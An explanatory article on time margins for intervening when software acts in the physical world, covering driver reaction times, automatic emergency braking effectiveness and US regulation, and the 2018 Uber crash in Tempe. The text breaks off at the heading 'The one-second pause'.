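# Response time when software acts in the physical world, and whether people can intervene in the seconds available

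## How the seconds are counted, and why some outputs cannot be reviewed first

Response time is the time from when a hazard appears until a person or machine has acted on it. It matters wherever software acts on physical things, such as cars that brake for pedestrians, cockpit instruments that signal pilots to climb, and trackside detectors that report overheated wheel bearings. Many plans for using software safely assume that somebody will review its output before anything happens. That works for a draft letter or a change to a program, which can wait for approval, but a car closing on a stopped lorry at motorway speed leaves no time for review. Whether anyone can intervene then depends on the time available minus the time needed to respond, a calculation road and nuclear engineers were doing long before current AI.

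Time available is the interval between the first usable sign of a hazard and the last moment at which an action still prevents the harm. Time required is how long a person or machine takes to detect the hazard, decide and act, plus how long the hardware takes to have its effect. The time margin is time available minus time required. If it is negative, the intervention comes too late. The same calculation determines how much notice an automated car must give before it hands control back to the driver, and how far a robot arm must stay from a person beside it.

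The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses similar terms for the work that plant staff do by hand after a fire. Its 2007 report, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, measures the available time up to the harm itself and counts the whole action, including the check that it worked, as time required. Either method works if no second is counted twice. For a moving vehicle, it is more useful to end the available time when braking must begin, because a car at 30 m/s needs more than four seconds of hard braking to stop.

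The NRC also separates feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that an action is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions, so the agency wants extra time allowed for problems such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel or smoke in the corridor. By that standard, an average response time is weak evidence of reliability. Operators may also start late. The calculation in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* has a separate term for the delay between the start of a fire and the first cue that reaches the control room, and this delay reduces the time left to respond.

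The time a response takes has four parts: sensing, deciding, acting, and the hardware taking effect. Marc Green, a specialist in driver reaction times, similarly divides braking time on his website, Visual Expert, into mental processing, the movement of the foot to the brake, and the response of the car, which does not stop the moment the driver presses the pedal. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which describes a computer model of how drivers avoid crashes, allows 0.2 s for the foot movement. Steering needs no change of pedal, and without this small delay for braking the model could not reproduce the difference between people's steering and braking times.

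A warning system adds another part before these. In *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026), a study of driver assistance and of cars that signal to one another by radio, a driver who relies on the car's sensors takes the ordinary reaction time plus the time the sensors need to detect the object. Engineers use "latency" for the delay that sensing, computing or transmitting adds before anything physical happens. The warning makes up for this delay if it speeds up the driver's perception by more than the time the sensors took, or if the sensors detect something the driver had not yet noticed.

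Machines can also stall between sensing and deciding. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports simulator tests of AI driving models whose internal state showed almost perfectly whether a hazard was present, with a score of 0.998 where 1 is perfect separation. In 24 scenes where only braking would avoid a stopped car, the simulated vehicle still hit it 54% of the time. The collisions disappeared when the researchers provided corrective guidance.

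### Outputs that can wait, and outputs that cannot

A reviewable output is a software output that has no physical effect until someone has had time to check and approve it. American medical regulation already uses a similar test. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which programs for doctors and nurses are not regulated as medical devices. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. In the FDA's view, software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails that condition because the clinician is unlikely to have the time.

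In the FDA's examples, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history and blood tests can stay outside the agency's oversight, but the same program falls under it if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The line is therefore not set at a particular number of seconds, and Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the agency has left open when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA reasons that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, grows when action is urgent because the user cannot weigh other information. Someone who approves an output in two seconds may not be checking it at all.

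On the road, speed and distance set the deadline. A driver approaching an obstacle at 30 m/s gets 30 m closer with each second of thought. No procedure or extra staff can recover that distance, whereas an editor who needs longer with a draft can ask for another day.

Waiting is therefore a choice with effects of its own. A draft changes nothing until someone approves it, but a car keeps moving until someone brakes, so waiting has the same effect as deciding not to brake. Sometimes that is the right decision. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues, 2026) combined simulator data with recordings from real roads to study how drivers respond when an oncoming car crosses the centre line. When the car crossed 2.5 s before impact, drivers began to brake about 1.0 s before impact on average. When it crossed about 3.5 s before impact, they began 1.3 s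 before. They therefore spent about 0.7 s of the extra second waiting to see what the other car would do. When the other driver did swerve back, late responses were associated with avoiding a collision, though waiting was bound to look good in those cases.

Nobody can undo a collision the way a programmer rolls back a faulty change or a writer restores yesterday's text. Acting at once is not a safe default either, because the action is also irreversible and may cause the crash it was meant to prevent, for example when a car brakes hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind.

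False alarms also make later alarms less effective. Designers usually set thresholds low to miss as few dangers as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how most alarms then turn out to be false, and operators lose trust and respond more slowly or stop responding. An earlier alert gives people more seconds to act, but it also gives the threat more time to go away by itself, which *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* identifies as a source of further false alarms. Anyone who sets the threshold for a collision warning has to balance extra seconds against more false alarms. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* recounts a 2016 accident on a fishing boat off Scotland, where the crew had switched off the flood alarm because it had woken them so often for nothing, and three of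 them drowned when the boat flooded.

Laboratory results on false alarms are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms reduced drivers' compliance with warnings, others in which compliance barely changed, and one in which false alarms helped, because people who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a real hazard. In the paper's own second experiment, participants ignored the warning sounds whether they were mostly right or often wrong. False alarms probably weaken later responses in many settings, but the size of the effect varies.

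### How long a surprised driver takes

Perception-response time is the time from a hazard becoming visible, or an alert sounding, to a person's first control action. In 2000, Green proposed an influential set of values after reviewing many earlier data sets. Drivers who know when and where a signal will come can get a foot to the brake in 0.70 to 0.75 s. They take about 1.25 s to respond to an unexpected but familiar signal, such as the brake lights of the car in front. For a real surprise, such as an object moving suddenly into the car's path, they take about 1.5 s, twice as long as when they expect the signal.

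American road design assumes that a driver takes 2.5 s to react. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) uses that figure to set stopping sight distance, the length of road that a driver must be able to see in order to stop. The figure is much longer than the typical driver's reaction time because a road has to work for slow drivers too. *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) reports reaction times from crashes and near-crashes recorded by instruments in ordinary people's cars. The mean was 1.3 s and the 90th percentile 2.2 s, and the paper recommends lowering the design value to 2.2 s. Its table of earlier experiments shows the same effect of expectation that Green found. Study averages were between 0.55 and 0.78 s for alerted drivers and between 0.96 and 2.11 s for unsuspecting ones, with distracted drivers at the top of the range.

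Road designers allow drivers much more time for harder choices. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019), the design manual of the American association of state highway officials, allows 14.0 to 14.5 s where a driver on an urban road must change speed, path or direction, because the driver first has to detect and recognise what the road requires. At 50 km/h a car covers about 200 m in that time. This is the closest thing in road engineering to a period for review, and engineers provide it by making the road visible from further away.

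Response time depends heavily on the urgency of the situation, as critics argued as early as 2000, but all these values present it as a fixed trait of the driver. When a traffic light turns yellow with the stop line already close, for example, the median response is below 1.0 s. Recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes later supported the critics by showing that drivers' braking depended strongly on how fast the vehicle ahead was growing in their field of view.

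It is also hard to decide when to start the clock outside a laboratory, where no experimenter sets the starting point. On a real road, a car approaching along a side street may be in plain view for many seconds before it fails to give way. The driver on the main road looks very slow if the clock starts when the car first comes into view, but may have been quick if it starts when the car should have slowed and did not. An inquiry that starts the clock too early will overestimate how long people had to respond.

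Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, tried to locate that moment by computation. The three work at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. They used a model that has learned from traffic data to predict, as a spread of probabilities, where each road user will be a little later, and they compared its earlier predictions with what then happened. The simplest of their measures is surprisal:

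S(x) = −log P(x)

P(x) is the probability the model had assigned to the observed event x. In base-two logarithms, an event with an even chance scores 1, and an event with one chance in a thousand scores about 10. The researchers demonstrated four such measures on two chosen recordings, one of a sudden cut-in and one of a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. For one of the new measures, the peak of surprise began earlier when the researchers compared events with predictions made further in advance, which is a concern for anyone who wants an objective moment to start counting from.

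A related model of response timing, also built on surprise, yields a rule of thumb. In 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes with attentive, unimpaired drivers, the best-fitting line was

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × build-up time

where the build-up runs from the first surprising evidence to the point at which it is plain that the gap is closing. Evidence that arrives all at once gives 0.63 s. Evidence that takes two seconds to accumulate gives 1.57 s. The fit is loose, with a correlation of 0.55, and people had to mark the start of each event by hand from video. It does help to explain why four simulator experiments on much the same task could report averages from 1.04 s to 3.16 s: the gaps between the cars and the force of the braking differed. No single number for human response time will serve in every case, and 1.5 s is a reasonable one for a sudden obstacle.

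### One obstacle at 30 m/s

Take a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a stationary obstacle in its lane. With speed v, response time t and deceleration a, the distance it needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the car travels before the brakes engage, and the second is the braking distance. A firm stop on a dry road slows the car at 7 m/s², which gives a braking distance of 900/14, or 64 m. The table adds the distance travelled during the response time, which is 1.5 s for a driver and 0.3 s for a machine, and repeats the calculation for a wet road at 4 m/s².

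| Road and responder | Before braking | Braking | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry, driver (1.5 s) | 45 m | 64 m | 109 m |
| Dry, machine (0.3 s) | 9 m | 64 m | 73 m |
| Wet, driver (1.5 s) | 45 m | 113 m | 158 m |
| Wet, machine (0.3 s) | 9 m | 113 m | 122 m |

Suppose that the obstacle comes into view on the dry road at 90 m. The time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, assuming that speed stays constant, is 3.0 s. Braking must begin while 64 m remain, and the car reaches that point after 0.86 s. A driver who responds in 1.5 s therefore has a time margin of −0.64 s, while the machine's is +0.56 s. If an obstacle first becomes visible between 73 m and 109 m away, only the machine can brake in time to avoid it. The machine also can't wait for a driver's permission, because its spare 0.56 s is less than an alerted driver needs just to get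 a foot to the brake.

Braking still helps when the margin is negative. The driver brakes over the last 45 m and hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s, with less than a third of the original kinetic energy. Time to collision is also an incomplete measure of danger, because it uses only distance and relative speed. Mao (2026) observes in *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics* that danger can also come from a road user who does something others don't expect.

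The 0.3 s is an assumption that favors the machine. Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, tested ten production cars against a pedestrian dummy that emerged from behind a fence. The cars had automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when a crash is imminent. The median time from when half the dummy was visible to full braking was 1.17 s, and single runs ranged from 0.76 to 1.97 s. In 12 of 207 runs, all in two of the ten cars, the system never activated. With 1.17 s in the formula, the machine needs about 99 m to stop, and the band in which it alone can stop shrinks from 36 m to roughly 10 m. This comparison slightly understates the machine's advantage, because Taylor's times include the build-up of braking force, which the driver's 1.5 s leaves out. The tests also ran at only 20 and 30 mph.

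Response time only partly decides the outcome. The NRC will not accept a manual action on timing alone. The plant must also have working equipment, instruments that show the need for the action, and procedures that staff have practised. More generally, the outcome also depends on the state of the hardware, the quality of the input and the options available, and all three matter for the car.

Hardware state is the condition of the equipment that must carry out the response, such as brakes, tyres, actuators and sensors. In the table, the loss of tyre grip on a wet road adds 48 m to the stopping distance. This is more than the 36 m difference between the driver and the machine, so a machine on the wet road needs more room than a person on the dry one. Neither can stop in the wet for an obstacle 90 m away, because braking alone takes 113 m. People also do not always use the grip they have. In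 the crash and near-crash recordings that Savolainen and colleagues present, drivers slowed at 6.7 m/s² on average, but in rural and high-speed settings the 10th percentile was 3.6 m/s², slightly below the wet-road figure.

Input quality is how accurate, complete and current the information is that a person or machine must act on. Poor light reduces the time available, because a driver sees an obstacle later, and increases the time the driver needs to respond. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) cites median driver response times of 1.38 s by day and 1.63 s at night. At 30 m/s, a vehicle travels 7.5 m in the extra time. Seeing the obstacle later can matter far more. At that speed, an obstacle first visible at 60 m is already within the braking distance, so neither a person nor a machine could respond fast enough to stop before reaching it.

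Options are the actions still physically possible and permitted at the moment of response. A driver who cannot stop in 90 m may be able to steer round the obstacle if the next lane is empty. If there is a barrier on one side and a lorry on the other, a driver with the same reflexes can only brake and hit the obstacle at a lower speed. Experiments have tended to measure when people respond and neglect what they choose to do, so Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) designed the simulator study in *Looking for an out* around the choice of manoeuvre. In the head-on conflicts Muttart and colleagues analysed, drivers steered right when the roadside was clear and rarely did so when anything stood there.

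## Collision warnings and automatic emergency braking in cars

Almost every new car sold in the United States has forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to an imminent crash ahead, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver. The two systems usually share sensors, but AEB can act later because a warning must come early enough to give a surprised driver about 1.5 s to get a foot to the brake.

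### From an echo to a braking command

A radar unit at the front of the car sends out radio waves and measures the distance to an object from the delay of the echo, which is 0.4 microseconds for an object 60 m ahead. It measures the closing speed from the Doppler effect, which raises the frequency of an echo from something that is getting nearer. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 20 m/s raises it by about 10 kHz. Dividing the 60 m distance by the 20 m/s closing speed gives a time to collision of 3.0 s.

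A single camera does not measure distance or speed directly. It can still yield a time to collision, because an object's image grows as the car approaches. If the image becomes s times as wide over an interval Δt, and the closing speed is constant, then

time to collision = Δt / (s − 1)

If an object's image grows from 100 to 103.5 pixels in a tenth of a second, the estimated time to collision is 0.1/0.035, or about 2.9 s. An error of one pixel in the measured growth changes the estimate to 2.2 s or 4.0 s. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but adds latency.

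The software must also work out whether the object is in the car's path. A moving car closes on a stopped lorry, a road sign and a bridge at the same speed, so closing speed does not distinguish them. A camera image shows what the object is and which lane it is in, so many cars combine a camera with radar.

*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes how a car responds when the distance and closing speed indicate an imminent crash. The car first warns the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration. It then applies the brakes if the driver does not respond, or adds braking force if the driver brakes too weakly to avoid the crash.

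### When to warn and when to brake

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a dry road, where it can slow at 7 m/s², needs 400/14, or 28.6 m, to stop. At its initial speed it would cover that distance in 1.43 s, so it must start braking at least 1.43 s before it would hit a stationary car ahead. For speed v and deceleration a, this minimum time to collision is v/(2a).

A driver who takes 1.5 s to respond travels another 30 m before braking, so the warning must sound 58.6 m from the obstacle, at a time to collision of 2.9 s. AEB that has already identified the obstacle can start braking at a time to collision of about 1.4 s, though in practice it must start slightly earlier because brakes take a moment to reach full force. For later warnings, the table gives the impact speed, √(v² − 2ad), where d is the distance left when braking starts.

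| What happens | Distance left when braking starts | Impact speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning at 2.9 s, driver brakes 1.5 s later | 28.6 m | none |
| Warning at 2.5 s, driver brakes 1.5 s later | 20 m | 11 m/s |
| Warning at 2.1 s, driver brakes 1.5 s later | 12 m | 15 m/s |
| Warning at 1.5 s, driver brakes 1.5 s later | 0 m | 20 m/s |
| Car brakes by itself at 1.4 s | 28.6 m | none |

If a warning comes 0.8 s late, the car still has 58% of its kinetic energy at impact. The car travels 30 m while the driver responds, however late the warning comes, so the distance lost to the delay is all taken from the distance available for braking.

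A driver can also respond in time but brake too gently to avoid a crash. A driver who starts braking 28.6 m away but slows at only 3.6 m/s², the low figure from Savolainen and colleagues' recordings, hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. If AEB raises the deceleration to 7 m/s², the car stops before reaching it.

Setting the warning at 2.9 s or more before a collision would cause some false warnings, because much can change in that time. If a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s steps into a lane 3.5 m wide when the car is 2.9 s away, they will have walked about 4.4 m and left the lane by the time the car arrives, so the warning was false. A pedestrian who steps out when the car is 1.4 s away will have walked only 2.1 m and will be in front of it. Measurement errors also grow with time. An error of 0.5 m/s in the pedestrian's speed shifts the predicted position by about 1.5 m at 2.9 s, but by about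 0.7 m at 1.4 s.

Attentive drivers set off false alarms too. A driver who has seen the stopped car and plans to brake firmly, at 4 m/s², can wait until 2.5 s before impact to start braking. A warning at 2.9 s would sound before then, even though the driver has already seen the car.

The timing of the warning is therefore a compromise between drivers who have not noticed the danger and those who have. AEB requires less of a compromise at this speed, because with 1.4 s left there are few ways for the danger to pass by itself. That advantage shrinks if the object appears suddenly. At 20 m/s, a car that takes 1.17 s to reach full braking (the median in Taylor's tests) would need the pedestrian to become visible about 2.6 s ahead, almost as early as a driver needs the warning.

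### How far warnings and braking have reduced crashes

The first American estimates of these systems' effectiveness came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation. At the time, carmakers sold the systems as options, so researchers could compare cars of the same model with and without them. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared their rates of police-reported crashes per insured vehicle year in 22 states from 2010 to 2014. The study also covered an early form of AEB that worked only up to 19 mph and gave no warning before braking.

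| System | Fewer rear-end crashes | Fewer rear-end crashes with injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning alone | 27% | 20% |
| Low-speed AEB without a warning | 43% | 45% |
| Warning plus AEB | 50% | 56% |

IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) first estimated the reduction from systems with automatic braking at about 40%, and the institute raised this to 50% after adding another carmaker and more crash data. Taken at face value, the table implies that adding AEB to a warning prevents about a third of the rear-end crashes that still happen with a warning alone, and 45% of those with injuries. Automatic braking alone also did better than a warning alone, as the timing would suggest.

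The comparison is imperfect because the cars with warnings alone and those with AEB came from partly different makes, and people who pay extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully. Still, the gap is large, especially for injuries. For pickup trucks, *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023) used crash data from 25 states between 2017 and 2020. It found 43% fewer rear-end crashes with AEB, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*.

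The newest large estimates come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. Nobody knew how far each car had driven, so the researchers used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It compares crashes that AEB should prevent, in which the car strikes another from behind, with crashes that AEB should not affect, in which another car strikes it:

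odds ratio = (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) / (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

effectiveness = 1 − odds ratio

Among cars with AEB, 115,248 struck another car and 364,432 were struck, a ratio of 0.32. Among cars without AEB, 467,649 struck another car and 618,350 were struck, a ratio of 0.76. The odds ratio is 0.42, a raw reduction of 58%. Cars with AEB are newer and differ in other ways. After the researchers adjusted for driver age, weather, speed limit, model year and other factors, the reduction was 49% (95% confidence interval 48 to 50%). It rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023.

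PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) split the crashes by injury severity. AEB reduced rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%, but those with fatal or serious injuries by only 41.8%. Nearly 90% of the injuries in the broader group were minor, and AEB was most effective against those.

Neither PARTS study isolates the effect of a warning, because every car with AEB also had forward collision warning and too few newer cars had a warning alone. The older insurance-institute figures are still the main evidence for the difference between a warning alone and a warning with automatic braking. PARTS did find a similar pattern in crashes where cars drift off the road. Lane departure warning alone did not significantly reduce these crashes, while systems that also steered reduced them by about 5%. Those differences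 are small, and the researchers did not know whether drivers had switched any of the systems off.

The evidence is much weaker for pedestrians. IIHS estimated in 2022 that pedestrian AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, and Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) still quoted that figure this April. PARTS' January 2025 study found a reduction of only 9% (confidence interval 3 to 14%). Its count also includes cyclists and people on scooters, whom some systems may not detect, which could explain part of the gap. The result also depends on the method, since the raw PARTS counts show a 26% reduction and the adjustments removed about two thirds of this apparent benefit. PARTS' November study put the reduction at 8.5% for all injury crashes and 10.0% for fatal or serious ones, again with wide intervals.

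A March 2026 study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, compared six bundles of driver assistance features on Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), the benefits grew as Mazda combined and updated the systems. CollisionWeek, a trade publication, reported that the bundles cut insurance claims by up to 39%, but that the average claim became more expensive, partly because sensors are expensive to replace. The bundles also included lane and headlight systems, so the 39% is not an estimate for AEB alone.

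### Worn tyres, blocked sensors, darkness and speed

The 1.4 s braking point assumes that the tyres can deliver a deceleration of 7 m/s². If worn tyres reduce that to 5 m/s², a car that starts braking at the same point hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it hits at 13 m/s, and it would need to start braking 2.5 s ahead to stop in time. A car cannot easily measure the available grip until it is already braking and the tyres start to slip. Designers can allow for poor grip by making the car brake earlier on every road, but that brings back the false alarms.

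In fleet data, PARTS also found AEB less effective on wet roads and in bad weather, but the study could not separate rain's effect on tyres from its effect on sensors. AEB was less effective in heavier vehicles too, with effectiveness rising by about 4% for every 1,000-pound decrease in rated weight. PARTS suggests longer braking distances as one possible reason.

A radar unit covered in snow or a camera behind a dirty windscreen may not detect an obstacle, and the driver may not know that they have to spot it unaided. Relying on AEB that has stopped working could be worse than driving without it, so a warning that a sensor is blocked matters nearly as much as the collision warning.

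Darkness makes objects harder for a camera to detect. According to NHTSA, 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. Axios reports that the 2022 IIHS work found AEB less effective at night, and PARTS found the same for rear-end crashes. PARTS found no such difference for pedestrian crashes, but it had only about 4,200 pedestrian and cyclist crashes involving cars with pedestrian AEB, which is probably too few to detect one.

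Speed is a harder problem because the last moment to brake comes earlier in proportion to it. At 40 m/s (90 mph), AEB has to start braking for a stationary obstacle 2.9 s and 114 m ahead. The driver's warning at 20 m/s comes equally early, with the same uncertainty about what will happen in the meantime, but a mistake by AEB at 40 m/s means hard braking from 90 mph. The last moment to brake depends on closing speed, however. A car at 40 m/s behind another at 30 m/s closes at only 10 m/s, and it has to slow by that much rather than stop. This may be why PARTS found AEB less effective on roads with low speed limits, which seems to contradict the calculation.

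### The harm from braking for nothing

Suppose a car at 20 m/s automatically brakes hard to a stop because of a shadow, with another car 20 m behind. The driver behind takes Green's 1.25 s to respond to the brake lights. Even if both cars brake equally hard, the second car needs 5 m more room to stop than it has, and hits the first at about 8 m/s. A brief false activation is less dangerous, but it can still startle the driver and those behind.

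AEB in the following car reduces the risk of a rear-end crash when the car ahead brakes suddenly. CollisionWeek reported in September 2025 on IIHS research at junctions with red-light cameras, where some drivers brake suddenly to avoid a fine. In that research, AEB reduced the resulting rear-end crashes. However, older cars without AEB will be on the road for many years.

Quasi-induced exposure is poorly suited to measuring the harm from false braking, because it treats being struck from behind as unrelated to AEB, and false braking would cause such crashes. More struck cars with AEB would lower the odds ratio and make AEB look more effective. If false braking raised the number of AEB cars struck from behind by 5%, the 49% reduction in rear-end crashes would really be about 46%, and the 9% pedestrian reduction would be about 4%. The 5% is only an illustration, but it suggests that the case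 for AEB against rear-end crashes would hold up under a moderate amount of false braking, while the case for pedestrian AEB is less secure. Cicchino's crash rates per insured vehicle year do not have this bias.

Fear of false braking can also lead engineers to switch the system off, as Uber did with the emergency braking of the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested older and newer cars from the same makers on the same day for *Automatic Emergency Braking*. The report calls for more work on high-speed braking and on keeping false positives low. These aims conflict because braking from higher speeds has to start earlier, when it is less certain that the car will crash.

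### The American standard

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require forward collision warning and AEB on all new passenger vehicles. The agency issued the requirement in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127). It expected the standard each year to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries. Carmakers petitioned for changes, and that November NHTSA (2024) clarified some details but kept the main requirements.

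Both the warning and the automatic braking must operate between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph) for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph) for a pedestrian. NHTSA tests cars only up to 100 km/h (62 mph). Above that speed, the car must still brake when a crash is imminent, but no test requires it to avoid the crash. NHTSA also refused the carmakers' request to define "operate" and "imminent" more precisely.

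In the track tests, the car must not touch the target. The pedestrian tests take place in both daylight and darkness. In some tests with a vehicle ahead, a robot presses the brake pedal to imitate a driver who brakes too weakly, and AEB must supply the rest of the braking. The 2023 proposal set the top test speed at 80 km/h without the robot's braking and 100 km/h with it.

In one test, both cars travel at 80 km/h, between 12 and 40 m apart, before the one in front brakes. If both brake equally hard from 12 m apart, the following car must start braking within 0.54 s to avoid a collision. Few drivers could react that quickly, even if they expected the car in front to brake. At 40 m the limit is 1.8 s, which is enough for a typical surprised driver.

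Two more tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. Both are known sources of misleading echoes, but two tests cannot represent everything a car might brake for in years of use.

The car must also light a warning lamp when a fault, such as a blocked sensor, prevents AEB from performing as required. Manufacturers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, although the system may deactivate automatically in certain situations. The standard does not cover worn parts. When carmakers objected that unlimited test runs could wear out components, NHTSA replied that the test does not evaluate the durability of parts that wear. A car that passes the test on good tyres may therefore fail to stop in time once they are worn.

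Carmakers objected mainly to the ban on any contact. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, cited NHTSA's own research, in which three cars began to brake at times to collision that varied by at least 0.15 s. A car travelling at 40 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² hits the target at 17 km/h if it starts braking 0.15 s too late. To pass every time, cars have to brake earlier than the average case requires, which makes false braking more likely. The petitioners asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h or to accept, for example, five successes in seven runs.

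NHTSA refused both. It argued that manufacturers are responsible for variation between their own cars, and that one car from model year 2023, sold at a below-average price, had met the requirements although its maker had not designed it to. The Alliance answered that even this car had touched the target in some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA also cited an IIHS test in which vehicles approach a stationary target at 70 km/h. The share of vehicles that avoided the target every time rose from 10% to 56% in a single model year. That was fast progress, but stopping from 100 km/h takes about twice the distance needed from 70 km/h.

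### The proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* to move the deadline for large carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 and to give small manufacturers until 2032. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency cited preliminary tests in which cars from model year 2025 had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It did not say in the announcement how many cars failed or by how much, so outsiders cannot yet judge how far the fleet is from compliance.

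The new tests are probably not the only reason. The law firm Sidley had noted that NHTSA's spring 2025 regulatory agenda already included a plan to change the deadline and the test requirements. In September 2025, NHTSA (2025) also postponed the tougher AEB tests and the new pedestrian tests by one model year in its New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for buyers.

The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that a car detects faults in its AEB and alerts the driver. Carmakers asked for such a procedure in 2024, but NHTSA turned them down. The agency now wants data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to respond.

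Safety groups objected the same day. Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, called the extension an "unnecessary delay". Cathy Chase heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups. She argued that the original deadline gave the industry more than five years to comply, with about three still left, and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. She also argued that the same government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking, and urged NHTSA not to weaken the rule's requirements.

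The 90% figure is weaker support than it appears, because even a very limited system can count as "some form of AEB". IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes the voluntary pledge that 20 carmakers made in 2016 and have now fulfilled. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in a test at 25 mph, so a car that still hits the target at 15 mph can pass. Many current systems do far better, and IIHS now tests at higher speeds and with motorcycle and lorry-trailer targets. But a car that meets the pledge may be far from able to avoid a vehicle at 62 mph or a pedestrian in the dark. This supports NHTSA's claim that some manufacturers need more time. It also supports Chase's concern about delay, because carmakers don't have to improve on the pledge until the standard takes effect.

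## A test driver watching a self-driving car: Tempe, 2018

AEB backs up a human driver, whereas in a self-driving test car the software drives and a person sits behind the wheel as the backup. On the night of 18 March 2018, one such car, a modified Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, and the car had been travelling at about 44 mph, just under the limit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

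### From first detection to impact

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 s before impact, when she was about 107 m ahead. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 s later. The software tracked her from then until the crash, but before the last 1.5 s it never predicted that she would be in the car's path.

The software predicted an object's path by combining its recorded movement with a typical goal for that type of object. For a vehicle, for example, the goal was to continue along its lane. The software assigned no goal to objects of unknown type and treated them as stationary. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the recorded movement and started again.

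| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
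| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each reset erased the software's record of her movement. At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer round her, but by 1.2 s there was no longer room.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it could have predicted her path only by tracking her consistently, because Uber had not programmed it to assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators they routinely met pedestrians crossing mid-block.

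### The one-second pause

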